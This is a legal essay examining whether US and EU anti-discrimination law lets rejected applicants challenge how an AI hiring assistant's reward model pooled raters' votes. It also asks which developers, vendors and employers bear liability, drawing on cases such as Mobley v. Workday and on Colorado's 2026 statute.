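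This wording came out of a dispute between the Supreme Court and Congress. Clara Watson, a Black bank teller in Texas, applied for four promotions and lost each to a white colleague. The bank had no formal criteria and relied on its supervisors' judgement. The Court held in *Watson* that disparate impact covers subjective decisions as well as standardised tests, because an employer could otherwise escape the law by adding a short interview to a biased test. But O'Connor, writing for four of the eight justices who took part, wrote that the claimant must isolate the specific practice responsible for the disparity.

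A majority of the Supreme Court adopted that view a year later in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). Filipino and Alaska Native workers held most of the unskilled jobs at two companies' salmon canneries, while white workers held most of the better-paid jobs. The workers blamed the disparity on several hiring practices together, including nepotism, separate hiring channels and a preference for rehiring. The Court required them to show that each practice had a significant disparate impact of its own.

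The majority accepted that some people would find this too demanding. It answered that claimants could obtain employers' records, and that the Uniform Guidelines required many employers to keep records on the individual components of a selection process. The EEOC now proposes to drop that record-keeping requirement too. If it does, one of the Court's reasons for thinking the rule fair to claimants will be weaker. (No employer's records would have described a developer's vote-pooling anyway.)

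Open Casebook, a collection of legal teaching materials, presents the Civil Rights Act of 1991 as Congress's attempt to nullify *Wards Cove*. Congress nonetheless kept the requirement to identify a particular practice, but softened it with the exception for inseparable elements.

A neural network seems to fit the exception very well, because nobody can inspect the finished assistant and find the parameters that encode the rule for pooling votes. An official memorandum on the 1991 Act also supports reading the exception broadly. It allows courts to analyse "functionally-integrated" practices as one, such as minimum height and weight requirements that both serve to measure strength.

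But the exception widens the practice under challenge, and our applicant needs to narrow it to the aggregation rule. Relying on the exception would only let her challenge the assistant as a whole, which she could probably do already. The exception also refers to the *respondent's* decision-making process. When the respondent is an employer, that process consists of running the assistant and choosing whom to interview. It doesn't include pooling the votes, which the developer had already done elsewhere.

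She could ignore the exception and name the aggregation rule as her particular practice, but this would be risky because a respondent who proves that a specific practice did not cause the disparity need not justify it. Suppose the developer retrains the assistant with equal weight for each group of raters, and the new version still advances 40% of white and 24% of Black applicants. The claim against the rule would fail, but a claim against the use of the assistant would survive. Most lawyers would therefore challenge the use of the assistant and mention the rule, if at all, when suggesting a less discriminatory alternative.

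The few authorities on AI hiring tools treat the use of the tool as the practice. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, counts "the use of AI" among the employment practices that disparate impact covers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about hiring software, a federal judge in California let older applicants pursue their claims together in 2025. The common policy that united them was the use of Workday's AI system to score, sort, rank or screen people, and the description of that policy did not include how Workday had trained the system. No court appears to have ruled on a reward model.

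In one respect, the aggregation rule is easier to challenge than the raters' judgements. The Supreme Court held in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011) that merely leaving decisions to local managers is not a specific employment practice. An applicant who complained only that the developer's contractors had harsh tastes would face the same objection, since the contractors were also using their own judgement. But the rule for combining their votes applies to every vote in the same way, and the developer could have chosen another.

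### Whether *Teal* helps

The best precedent for examining one part of a selection process is the US Supreme Court's *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Winnie Teal and three other Black employees of a state agency had been provisional supervisors for almost two years when they failed the written exam required to keep the posts. About 54% of Black candidates passed, compared with almost 80% of white candidates. A month before the trial, the state promoted 46 of the candidates who had passed, and took steps to include a significant number from minorities. Overall, 22.9% of Black candidates were promoted, compared with 13.5% of white candidates. The state argued that a process with this result could not have discriminated against Black candidates.

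The Court disagreed by five votes to four. Title VII forbids an employer to "limit, segregate, or classify" applicants in any way that would "tend to deprive any individual of employment opportunities". The majority read this as protecting each person's chance to compete, whatever happened to other members of her group. The exam had already removed Teal from consideration, so a fair final result did not help her.

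Supporters of the claim about training choices can draw on this ruling. The phrase "in any way" is broad, and the ruling stops employers from using a good overall result to defend a bad component. Suppose our employer adds a second stage so that 50 Black applicants, or 40%, succeed. Under *Teal*, the applicants whom the assistant rejected at the first stage for features of dialect could still complain, even though the overall rates now match. On this view, the aggregation rule is another component, earlier in the process, and an employer should not be able to protect it from challenge by buying the software from someone else.

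The other side has an obvious reply, and I think most judges would find it persuasive.

The exam in *Teal* rejected people, and the case began with a comparison of pass rates. The Court described the exam as a "pass-fail barrier". A reward model doesn't reject anyone, and its aggregation rule has no pass rate to compare because applicants don't take it.

Justice Powell also suggested, in a footnote to his dissent, that employers could get around the ruling by making a test part of one overall hiring decision, because even on the majority's reasoning only the final decisions would then have to be free of disparate impact. A reward model is about as fully integrated into a larger process as a component can be. *Watson* closed part of this loophole six years later by letting claimants challenge mixed and subjective systems, but it did not give them a right to have every component judged separately.

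So *Teal* probably applies to the assistant when the employer uses it for initial screening, and with some effort it could probably be extended to the way the assistant marks down dialect. It does not obviously apply to the aggregation rule that caused the assistant to mark dialect down.

An aggregation rule may be closer to the way an employer combines exam results than to the exam itself. Michael Briscoe, a Black firefighter in New Haven, Connecticut, did very well in the oral part of a promotion exam and badly in the written part. The city weighted the written part at 60% and the oral part at 40%, which left him too far down the list to be promoted. He sued over the weighting alone. In *Briscoe v. City of New Haven* (2011), a federal appeals court let his suit proceed, holding that earlier litigation over the same exam did not bar it, but the court did not rule on the weighting.

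A weighting formula is an aggregation rule in the ordinary sense, but New Haven combined Briscoe's own scores, while a developer combines strangers' opinions of sample assessments. If an employer averaged a panel's votes on each applicant, the averaging would plainly be open to challenge, but the argument gets harder with each step between the votes and the applicant.

The delay between adopting a rule and using it is less of a problem. In *Lewis v. City of Chicago* (2010), the Supreme Court allowed would-be firefighters to challenge a cut-off score each time the city used it to choose a new batch of candidates, not only when the city first adopted it. An employer that screens CVs today cannot defend itself by saying that someone settled the scoring last year.

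Courts may also examine human comparisons without treating them as the challenged practice. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), a paper mill defended its aptitude tests with a study that compared workers' test scores with supervisors' rankings of those workers. The supervisors had judged which of two workers "did a better job", much as raters choose between two answers. The Supreme Court rejected the study, partly because this standard was vague and nobody could tell what criteria the supervisors had used. An employer that defended its assistant by citing raters' approval would invite the same questions about who the raters were, what the developer asked them and how it combined their replies.

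### Policies in housing cases

Housing law also has a practice requirement. A Texas non-profit complained that a state agency was awarding too many tax credits for low-income housing in mainly Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. But it held that a claim based on a statistical disparity fails unless the claimant identifies a policy of the defendant that causes the disparity, and called for a "robust causality requirement".

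The Court also remarked that a developer's decision to put up one building in one place may not be a policy. A company that trains tenant-screening software could try the same argument, since it may have chosen its aggregation rule once, for one training run. This defence seems weak, because that one choice affects how the software treats every tenant who applies.

Causation is a more serious difficulty. *Pleading for Housing Justice* (Morris-Sammons, 2025) argues that courts since 2015 have demanded a direct link between a policy and the disparity, and have left out the history of segregation that would help explain the disparity. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, is especially strict. According to the Pro Bono Desk Manual's *Discriminatory Effect*, the court requires proof that a change in how the defendant enforced a policy caused the disparity,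 or that the policy made the minority group the dominant group among those affected.

This test would better suit claims about training when the developer has changed its method. If a developer switched from pooling votes to majority voting between two versions of its software, and rejections of Black tenants rose, the claimant could at least point to that change. She would have no change to point to if the developer had always pooled votes in the same way.

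### Labels, targets and classifications

Legal scholars examined design choices before reward models became common. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) showed how each step of building a predictive model can disadvantage a protected group. An employer that wants to predict who will be a good employee must first decide what "good" means. It might choose high sales or long service, and groups may differ more on one measure than on the other. Someone must then label past examples as good or bad, and a model trained on prejudiced labels will reproduce the prejudice.

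An aggregation rule belongs at this point in Barocas and Selbst's account. In the CV example, three raters may disagree about which assessment is better, and the rule determines which label the pair receives. It also determines whether the reward model predicts the approval of most raters, of the average rater or of each group equally. Barocas and Selbst therefore offer a good reason to regard the rule as a source of discrimination. That does not settle whether a claimant can challenge the rule separately, and they were pessimistic about disparate impact claims even against finished models. They thought an employer whose model actually predicts a legitimate measure of performance would often be able to justify it.

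Kim (2017), in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*, took a more hopeful view of the statute. She argued that the ban on practices that "limit, segregate, or classify" people applies directly to what she called classification bias, the use of classification schemes that worsen inequality along lines such as race or sex. She thought courts should not simply apply the rules they developed for written tests.

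Her reading would make it easier to challenge the assistant, which the employer uses to sort applicants into those who advance and those who do not. It would help less in challenging the aggregation rule, which the developer used to sort pairs of sample assessments rather than applicants.

### Provisions, criteria and practices in EU law

The EU's Race Equality Directive and its Framework Directive on employment define indirect discrimination in nearly the same words. It occurs when an apparently neutral "provision, criterion or practice" would put people with a protected characteristic "at a particular disadvantage", unless there is an objective justification. Unlike American law, the directives do not require a claimant to separate each practice from the others. Because the definition says "would", a claimant can challenge a rule for the disadvantage it is liable to cause.

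The leading case is *CHEZ* (2015). An electricity company in the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa placed its meters about 1.7 metres high in most districts, but six or seven metres high in a mostly Roma district. The company said residents there had tampered with meters. Anelia Nikolova, a shopkeeper in the district who was not Roma, could not read her meter and complained.

The EU Court of Justice allowed her to rely on the Race Equality Directive. It held that a practice causes a "particular disadvantage" if it disadvantages people of a given ethnic origin in particular, even if the disadvantage is not especially serious. The court also treated the policy as possible direct discrimination, because the company seemed to have assumed that Roma residents were to blame for the tampering.

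EU law has no four-fifths rule either. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met a British condition for bringing unfair dismissal claims, a ratio of 0.89. The Court of Justice thought this gap too small to suggest discrimination at first sight, but added that a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted for a long time. Our invented gap of 40% to 24% is much larger.

A claimant may not have to explain how the disadvantage arises. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court considered a civil service test that older candidates and those from ethnic minorities failed more often, for reasons nobody could identify. Britain was still in the EU, and its law followed the directives. The judges held that the candidates had to show that the test disadvantaged their group, but not why. This greatly helps a claimant facing an opaque AI system, but it also gives her little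 reason to look for the aggregation rule.

If she did find the rule, the wording would probably cover it, since "Count every vote equally" is a neutral criterion in the ordinary sense. It is less clear whether this criterion puts applicants at a disadvantage, because the developer applied it to raters. In *CHEZ* the high meters affected the residents immediately. Here the effect also depends on the raters' opinions, the training and the employer's decision to trust the result. The directives do not exclude a chain of this length, but the Court of Justice has not accepted one.

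In *SCHUFA* (2023), a data protection case, the Court of Justice held that a German credit agency was making an automated decision when it produced a score on which lenders relied heavily. The judges were worried that people would otherwise be left unprotected in a gap between the agency and the lender. The case shows that the court is willing to look past the last step in a process. But the agency was scoring a particular person, whereas a reward model in training scores sample text.

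### Whether some algorithms discriminate directly

*Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth, 2023) argues that some algorithmic bias is direct discrimination under European and British law, although most writers assume it is indirect. The difference matters because an employer can justify indirect discrimination, but can justify direct discrimination only in a few situations, mainly those involving age.

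The argument takes two forms. The first concerns criteria that track a protected characteristic so closely that using them amounts to using the characteristic. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of state pension age swim for free. That age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so a 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not. The House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination, although the council meant no harm. An algorithm can learn such a criterion without anyone specifying it. Amazon abandoned an experimental recruitment tool after it learned to mark down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".

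The other way concerns human prejudice. A person who rejects someone because of race discriminates directly, even if the prejudice is unconscious. Adams-Prassl and her co-authors argue that the same can be true when a system learns from prejudiced decisions.

 

In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London screened applicants with a program that a staff member had written to imitate the school's own selectors. The program matched their choices more than 90% of the time, partly by marking down women and people with non-European names. The Commission for Racial Equality found in 1988 that the school had discriminated.

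This second argument could matter a good deal for reward models, which learn from human judgements. If some raters preferred harsh assessments because the writing sounded Black to them, their prejudice would be in the data, and the aggregation rule would determine how much of it reached the assistant. *CHEZ* also supports the argument, since the judges were willing to treat a stereotype behind a policy as a sign of direct discrimination.

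One reply is that dialect is a much looser match for race than pension age was for sex, and after *Jyske Finans* the Court of Justice is unlikely to accept such a loose link. Another is that the prejudice is hard to attribute to anyone in particular. The raters made no decision about any applicant, and the employer that did decide may know nothing about the raters. At St George's, by contrast, the same institution supplied the past judgements, built the program and turned people away.

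The argument also applies poorly in the United States, where disparate treatment generally requires proof of intent. Even in Europe, judges may hesitate to call bias direct if that would leave the user of a valuable system no chance to justify it. The theory is most convincing for a case like Amazon's and least convincing where a protected group does only somewhat worse, for a mixture of reasons.

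### Cases that looked inside a system

Regulators and courts have examined how some systems work, though not how a reward model does. In 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta over housing adverts on Facebook and settled the case the same day. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* notes that the Fair Housing Act expressly covers advertising. The government objected to targeting options that let advertisers select or exclude people by protected characteristics, to a tool that found users similar to an advertiser's existing audience, and to the algorithm that chose which eligible users saw an advert.

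Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum available, and withdrew the audience tool. It also built a system that compares the people who see a housing advert with those eligible to see it, and adjusts delivery to narrow differences by sex and estimated race. The government had challenged what an algorithm used and how it worked, but the remedy set targets for who sees the adverts and left Meta to decide how to train its models.

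The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights reached a similar conclusion in February 2025. Researchers had placed job adverts on Facebook without specifying men or women, and Facebook showed an advert for receptionists almost entirely to women and one for mechanics mostly to men. The Institute, whose rulings are not binding, found that Meta had discriminated on the basis of sex and should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm.

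Facebook's delivery system learns partly from users' clicks, so, like a reward model, it combines many people's choices into one signal. The case is therefore fairly similar to a complaint about an aggregation rule. But the Institute condemned the uneven delivery of the adverts, and did not need to decide whether Meta should have combined the clicks differently.

In 2020 the labour court in Bologna, Italy, examined a formula in more detail. Deliveroo ranked its riders partly by reliability and gave those with better rankings first choice of shifts. A rider who cancelled late lost points whatever the reason, including a strike. The court held that this was indirect discrimination, because a rule that ignored the reasons for absence put workers who went on strike at a particular disadvantage. The court judged the scoring rule itself, as a claimant against a reward model would want, but Deliveroo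 applied that rule directly to its riders, not to a model's outputs.

The action closest to training data is a July 2025 settlement between the Massachusetts attorney general and Earnest Operations, a student loan company. Earnest paid $2.5 million. The attorney general alleged that its lending model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that a separate rule automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. She also alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact and had trained them on arbitrary, discretionary human decisions.

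That last allegation treats the choice of human judgements as a fault in its own right. Earnest settled, so no court decided whether such a choice is a practice under discrimination law. The attorney general also tied the racial disparity most clearly to the college default rate, not to the human decisions in the training data. And Earnest used its models to decide on its own loans, so no separate developer could argue that it had never dealt with the applicants.

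## Who owes the duty, and who can enforce it

Earnest was both developer and lender, but AI screening often involves several companies. Take the CV assistant again, with the same aggregation rule, and suppose it came about in one of these ways:

- The employer tuned an existing model itself, with its own recruiters as raters.
- A vendor trained the assistant and sold it to employers as a screening product.
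- A general model maker trained a chatbot for all kinds of work, and a customer turned it into a screening tool by writing instructions for it.

A rejected applicant loses the same opportunity whoever chose the rule that led to the rejection. But discrimination statutes mostly bind employers, lenders, landlords and service providers, and the company that chose the rule may be none of these.

Non-discrimination law applies most easily to an employer that tunes its own model. Title VII binds private employers with at least 15 employees, and writing their own software does not exempt them. Such an employer also has a weaker objection that pooling the votes was not part of its own decision-making process, because it pooled the votes of its own recruiters.

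### When a vendor stands in for the employer

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's human resources software and got none of them. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within the hour. He sued Workday instead of the employers, and Workday replied that the federal discrimination statutes do not cover software vendors.

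In July of that year, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, let his disparate impact claims over race, age and disability go ahead in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Lin, 2024). Title VII and the federal statutes on age and disability all define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Appeals courts elsewhere had already held that an agent is liable in its own right when an employer hands it a function that employers traditionally perform, such as hiring. Mobley alleged that Workday's customers had done this by letting its software reject some applicants and recommend others for interview.

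In *Spirt* (1982), one of Lin's precedents, a company ran a pension plan for employers using mortality tables that led to higher payments for men. The appeals court held the company liable as the employers' agent. Lin observed that, under Workday's argument, the company could have avoided liability by selling the employers an automated system that did the same calculations.

Lin also gave Workday's lawyer a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers don't know. The lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination against an employer would require the employer to know what the tool did. She concluded that without liability for agents, nobody would be held responsible for the intentional discrimination.

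Under Lin's theory, a spreadsheet's maker is not an employer's agent when the employer uses the program to sort applicants by birth date and filter out everyone over 40, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. The same is true of an email provider whose service delivers the rejections. Lin dismissed the argument that Workday was an employment agency, since agencies find candidates for employers and Mobley had found the jobs himself. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination.

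In May 2025, Lin allowed applicants aged 40 and over to sue Workday as a group (U.S. District Court, N.D. California, 2025). Workday had objected that some tools might train on different employers' preferences and so affect applicants differently, but the law firm Proskauer reports that Lin rejected this as a reason to keep the claims apart. However, the group excludes people whom employers screened only on criteria the employers had chosen, as Strydom (2026) notes in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, and for them Workday's software is like the spreadsheet.

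This distinction matters for a reward model. If the vendor picks the raters and pools their votes, the resulting preference for style X is plainly the vendor's work. If the tool learns from each employer's past choices, the vendor can argue that it only automated the employer's taste, though it still decided how to combine those choices. Lin deferred the question of what caused any disparity.

### *Raines* and the California claims

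California's Fair Employment and Housing Act similarly defines "employer" to include any person acting as an employer's agent "directly or indirectly". Kristina Raines had a job offer as a food service aide, conditional on a medical screening by a contractor, U.S. Healthworks. By her account, the questionnaire asked about matters such as venereal disease and hair loss, and when she declined to give the date of her last menstrual period, the exam ended and the employer withdrew the offer.

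In *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group*, a unanimous California Supreme Court held that a business acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable if it has at least five employees and carries out, on the employer's behalf, activities that the Act regulates (Jenkins, 2023). The court had earlier refused to make individual supervisors liable, but it reasoned that a business is better able than a supervisor to pay for legal advice and to negotiate with the employer over who bears the risk. It left open whether the employer's control over the agent matters (Supreme Court of California, *Supreme Court Minutes*, 2023).

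This ruling became relevant to Mobley's case when he and three new claimants added claims under the California Act. In March 2026, Lin found that they had not shown enough of a connection with California. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* concluded that this order did little to change the case. The claimants amended their complaint, and on 22 June 2026 Lin let the California claims proceed.

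In *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe two parts of the June ruling that affect suppliers. Workday had argued that its liability must depend on its customers' liability. Lin relied on *Raines* to answer that an agent is liable for its own part in the regulated activity. She also held that California law can cover applicants in other states, because the claimants alleged that Workday designed, developed and ran its tools from its California headquarters. According to the trade publication HR Dive, Workday did not dispute that it had trained the tools there.

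This is the closest the rulings in *Mobley* have come to addressing training. But Judge Lin was deciding where the conduct took place, and she relied on Workday's participation in hiring decisions through its tools. A company that trained a model in California but never screened anyone would be in a different position.

The case is still unresolved. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that the applicants asked for class status in September. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim.

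According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says in the filings that it "made none of the decisions", that recruiters at each employer did, and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined. It also says that two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. So far she has ruled mainly on what the claimants allege, and no court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. Workday denies that they do, and told Reuters that they look only at job qualifications (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026).

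Housing law lets plaintiffs sue a vendor more directly. The Fair Housing Act forbids making a home unavailable because of race or another protected characteristic, mostly without listing who must comply. In *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions* (2023), a federal judge in Massachusetts let disparate impact claims go ahead against SafeRent, which scores prospective tenants. The company settled the next year for about $2.3 million. Credit law is narrower. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act binds creditors, which can include businesses that regularly take part in credit decisions, but it is not clear that a company that only sells a scoring model takes part in them.

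### One step further back

The court in *Mobley* has not had to decide whether a separate supplier behind the vendor also owes the duty. Some of the disputed features come from HiredScore, which was a separate company until Workday bought it in 2024. The question would arise directly if one company made a general model and its customer used it to build the screening tool.

An applicant could start from the model's function. Lin looked at the function an employer had handed over, regardless of how the agent performed it. A language model that reads a CV and recommends rejection takes part in the decision, unlike a spreadsheet. Many general models also run on their maker's servers, so the maker's equipment handles every application. Agency law recognises subagents, whom an agent appoints to do part of its work for the employer, and California's words "directly or indirectly" might help to cover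 them.

The model maker has a stronger defense than Workday had. It sold access to a general tool on the same terms to everyone, and probably never agreed to act for this employer or even knew of it. Under *Raines*, an agent can be liable only if it carries out regulated activities on an employer's behalf, and training a chatbot to write pleasing answers is not a regulated activity. In *Spirt*, the liable company was the one that applied the mortality tables to employees, so the case is not authority for suing whoever compiled the tables, whose role is closer to that of a reward model's trainer.

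Lin's worry about a gap in the law is also less pressing here. Her hypothetical concerned intentional discrimination, for which an employer unaware of the bias would not be liable. Disparate impact does not require intent, so an employer that unknowingly uses a biased model is still liable for the result. The applicant can sue the employer, although the employer may be unable to retrain the model.

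Two other theories look weak. The "indirect employer" theory, which Lin did not need to decide, makes a company liable for interfering with someone's relationship with an employer. In the leading case, *Sibley Memorial Hospital v. Wilson* (1973), a hospital stopped a male private nurse from reaching female patients who wanted to hire him. A model maker has no comparable control over a particular applicant. California also forbids anyone to aid or abet discrimination, but Mobley's aiding-and-abetting claim failed in 2024 even against Workday, which was much more directly involved in hiring.

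Courts may well accept the agency theory for a vendor that sells screening, but probably not for a general model maker whose customer set up the screening on its own. A maker that markets its model for recruitment, or helps a customer tune it for that purpose, would fall between the two. A firm that sells only a reward model or a set of raters' votes has an even less direct connection to the applicant.

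### Colorado's rules on sharing the blame

Colorado's governor signed a law addressing this problem on 14 May 2026, to replace the state's 2024 AI Act, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The law, enacted as the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers technology that materially influences decisions on jobs, homes, loans, insurance, education, health care and essential government services.

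Under section 6-1-1707, a developer or deployer "may be held liable" under existing state discrimination law for a decision that such technology influenced. The Act creates no new private right to sue, so an applicant still needs a claim under another statute, usually the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act. Lawyers will probably argue over whether section 1707 extends that statute to developers or only confirms their liability where the statute already covers them. The broader reading fits the wording better, since the section would otherwise do little for claimants.

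Courts must divide liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. Suppose a court awards a job applicant $100,000 and finds the employer 70% at fault and the vendor 30%. The vendor owes $30,000. If the vendor is bankrupt, the applicant can't collect that share from the employer unless existing law allows it.

Unlike federal law, this rule gives a court a reason to look at training. Disparate impact is mostly about effects, and a claimant can win without showing that anyone was careless. But to divide fault between the employer and the vendor, the court has to compare what each did. If the employer used the tool as directed, the vendor's choice of raters and its method of combining their votes would be obvious things to examine. The court would examine them only after the applicant had established discrimination in the decision itself.

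A developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the technology in a way the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". This limit gives little protection to a vendor of CV-screening software when an employer uses it to screen CVs, but much more to the maker of a general model. The Act also excludes conversational tools from its definition of decision-making technology if nobody intends, markets or configures them for such decisions and a usage policy forbids that use. An employer that configures a chatbot for hiring would take it outside this exclusion, but the maker could still rely on the limit on developer liability.

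The definition of a developer reaches further up the supply chain than *Mobley*. It includes anyone who develops a component designed, marketed or contracted to be part of a covered system, unless someone else added the component without its maker's actual knowledge. A language model sold for use inside recruitment software fits this description well.

A reward model is less clearly a component, because it shapes the language model during training but is usually left out of the finished system. Its maker could argue that it was never "part of" that system. Even the maker of a component that is included could dispute liability, because the liability section refers to the developer's "covered" technology and does not mention components again. An employer that builds a tool purely for its own use is not a developer under the Act, but it has the responsibilities of a deployer.

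Section 1707 also voids contract terms that make a developer or deployer cover the other's liability for the other's own discriminatory acts or omissions, though either may buy insurance. A vendor in Colorado therefore can't use its standard terms to shift the cost of its own training choices onto its customers. The ban does not protect a deployer that used the technology in a way the developer never intended, provided the developer met its documentation duties. In *Raines*, by contrast, the California Supreme Court expected employers and their agents to negotiate this kind of indemnity, and treated that as a reason liability would be bearable.

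The documentation duties are modest. Developers must tell deployers the intended uses, the categories of training data so far as they know them, and the known limitations. They need not explain how they combined raters' judgements, and they may protect trade secrets. A developer that retrains its model with a different aggregation rule must notify deployers if it should know that the change is likely to affect the outputs materially. Only the state attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 must usually give the company 60 days to fix a violation.

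### California, Illinois and New Jersey

Other states have adapted their general discrimination laws. California's Civil Rights Council, which makes rules under the Act at issue in *Raines*, issued regulations on automated decision systems that took effect on 1 October 2025. They treat a company as an employer's agent if it performs a function that employers traditionally perform, such as screening, even when it does so through software. They also require employers to keep the relevant records for four years and allow courts to consider whether a company tested its system for bias.

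From 1 January 2026, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act bars employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in hiring, promotion and other employment decisions. It also bars them from using postal codes as a substitute for a protected characteristic. The amendment places these duties on employers, so a vendor faces less legal risk in Illinois than in California or Colorado.

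New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted detailed rules on disparate impact in December 2025. They cover employment, housing, lending and services open to the public, and they expressly address automated tools. The division had advised in January 2025 that an employer can be liable for a tool that another company built. None of the three states names the trainer of an underlying model, though New Jersey and California both forbid any person to aid or abet discrimination.

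### What the federal agencies have dropped

In April 2024 the EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley's theories against Workday. President Trump reversed federal policy on 23 April 2025 by signing Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules and to review pending cases that relied on them.

| Agency | Action | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Final rule of 10 December 2025 removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, which covers recipients of federal funds | Took effect at once, but only for bodies that this department funds |
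| EEOC | Memo of September 2025 told staff to close pending disparate impact complaints by the end of that month | Ended the agency's own investigations; complainants could still go to court |
| Education Department | Subject to the April 2025 order | Has its own Title VI regulation, which the Justice Department's rule did not amend |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The April 2025 order gave it 45 days to review pending cases | Has no disparate impact statute of its own, but enforces the credit statute against many lenders that are not banks |
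| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Proposed in November 2025 to remove the "effects test" from its credit regulation | Weakens the main official support for disparate impact claims by borrowers |
| Housing Department (HUD) | Proposed in January 2026 to delete its disparate impact regulation | Leaves the test to the courts |

These actions differ in legal force. An executive order binds agencies but cannot amend a statute, and an agency memo binds even fewer people. The Office of Legal Counsel's June 2026 opinion against the Uniform Guidelines guides the executive branch, but judges can disagree with it.

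Disparate-impact claims have the strongest legal basis in employment, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. Housing claims rest on the Supreme Court's reading of the Fair Housing Act in *Inclusive Communities*, which HUD cannot overrule by deleting a regulation. Credit claims are less secure because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not explicitly mention disparate impact, the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows such claims, and lower courts have relied partly on the regulation that the CFPB set out to change. But since *Loper Bright* (2024), courts have had to interpret statutes for themselves, so the CFPB's new view does not bind them.

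The Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals cannot sue under Title VI's disparate impact regulations. When a federal agency stops enforcing those regulations, nobody can sue in its place. A university that screens applicants with an AI model is therefore less exposed to disparate impact claims under Title VI than an employer is under Title VII.

### Who can still sue in the United States

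A rejected job applicant can still bring a disparate impact claim herself. She must first file a charge with the EEOC, generally within 180 days, or 300 where a state agency handles such complaints. Once the EEOC gives her notice of her right to sue, she has 90 days to go to court. Tenants and borrowers can sue without going to an agency first. Older applicants have a harder time in some places, because two federal appeals courts have held that the age discrimination statute lets employees, but not applicants, bring disparate impact claims.

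State attorneys general and civil rights agencies can also act under state law, as Massachusetts did against Earnest. Unlike private applicants, they can usually demand documents before filing a case. This helps considerably with claims about training, because an applicant cannot learn how a developer pooled its raters' votes until she is well into a lawsuit.

The federal withdrawal therefore affects investigation more than it affects applicants' legal rights. Few applicants could pay for experts to analyse a language model over one lost job, so private enforcement depends heavily on group claims. This makes the March 2027 hearing in *Mobley* more important than an ordinary procedural dispute. If Lin makes the applicants proceed one at a time, most of them will probably give up, whatever the merits of the agency theory.

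### Whom the EU directives bind

EU law divides its protection between several directives, which member states must write into national law.

| Directive | Characteristics | Fields |
|---|---|---|
| 2000/43 | Racial or ethnic origin | Work, education, social protection, health care, goods and services, housing |
| 2000/78 | Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Work and vocational training |
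| 2006/54 | Sex | Work, including occupational pensions |
| 2004/113 | Sex | Goods and services, except media content, advertising and education |
| 2023/2225 | Nationality, residence and the grounds in the EU Charter | Conditions for getting consumer credit |

The consumer credit directive is the newest, and its rules are due to apply from 20 November 2026. It extends protection for characteristics such as religion, disability and age beyond the workplace. A lender whose model scores borrowers lower for being older may then face a claim based on EU rules, whereas previously such a claim depended entirely on national law.

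The directives do not define "employer" as Title VII does. The race directive and the framework directive apply "to all persons" in the public and private sectors, in relation to matters that include selection criteria and recruitment conditions. On a broad reading, this covers a vendor that writes selection criteria into software. It would also cover the maker of a general model, but only if training choices count as selection criteria, and the EU Court of Justice has not said that they do.

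A claimant also needs a basis in national law, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on a private company. Member states often make only the employer pay compensation. Germany's Federal Labour Court held in 2014 that a rejected applicant could claim compensation under the equal treatment act from the prospective employer, but not from the recruitment firm that had handled the application. If a recruitment firm does not owe compensation under that act, the supplier of a reward model is unlikely to owe it either.

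Both directives treat an instruction to discriminate as discrimination. An employer that tells a vendor to screen out women, or people with Turkish names, is liable for giving the instruction. This could matter at the design stage if a developer instructed raters, in its guidelines, to prefer assessments that marked down people of a certain ethnic origin. Even then, the developer could object that the raters were judging sample text and not treating any person worse. On any ordinary understanding, an instruction to count every vote equally is not an instruction to discriminate, whatever its effects.

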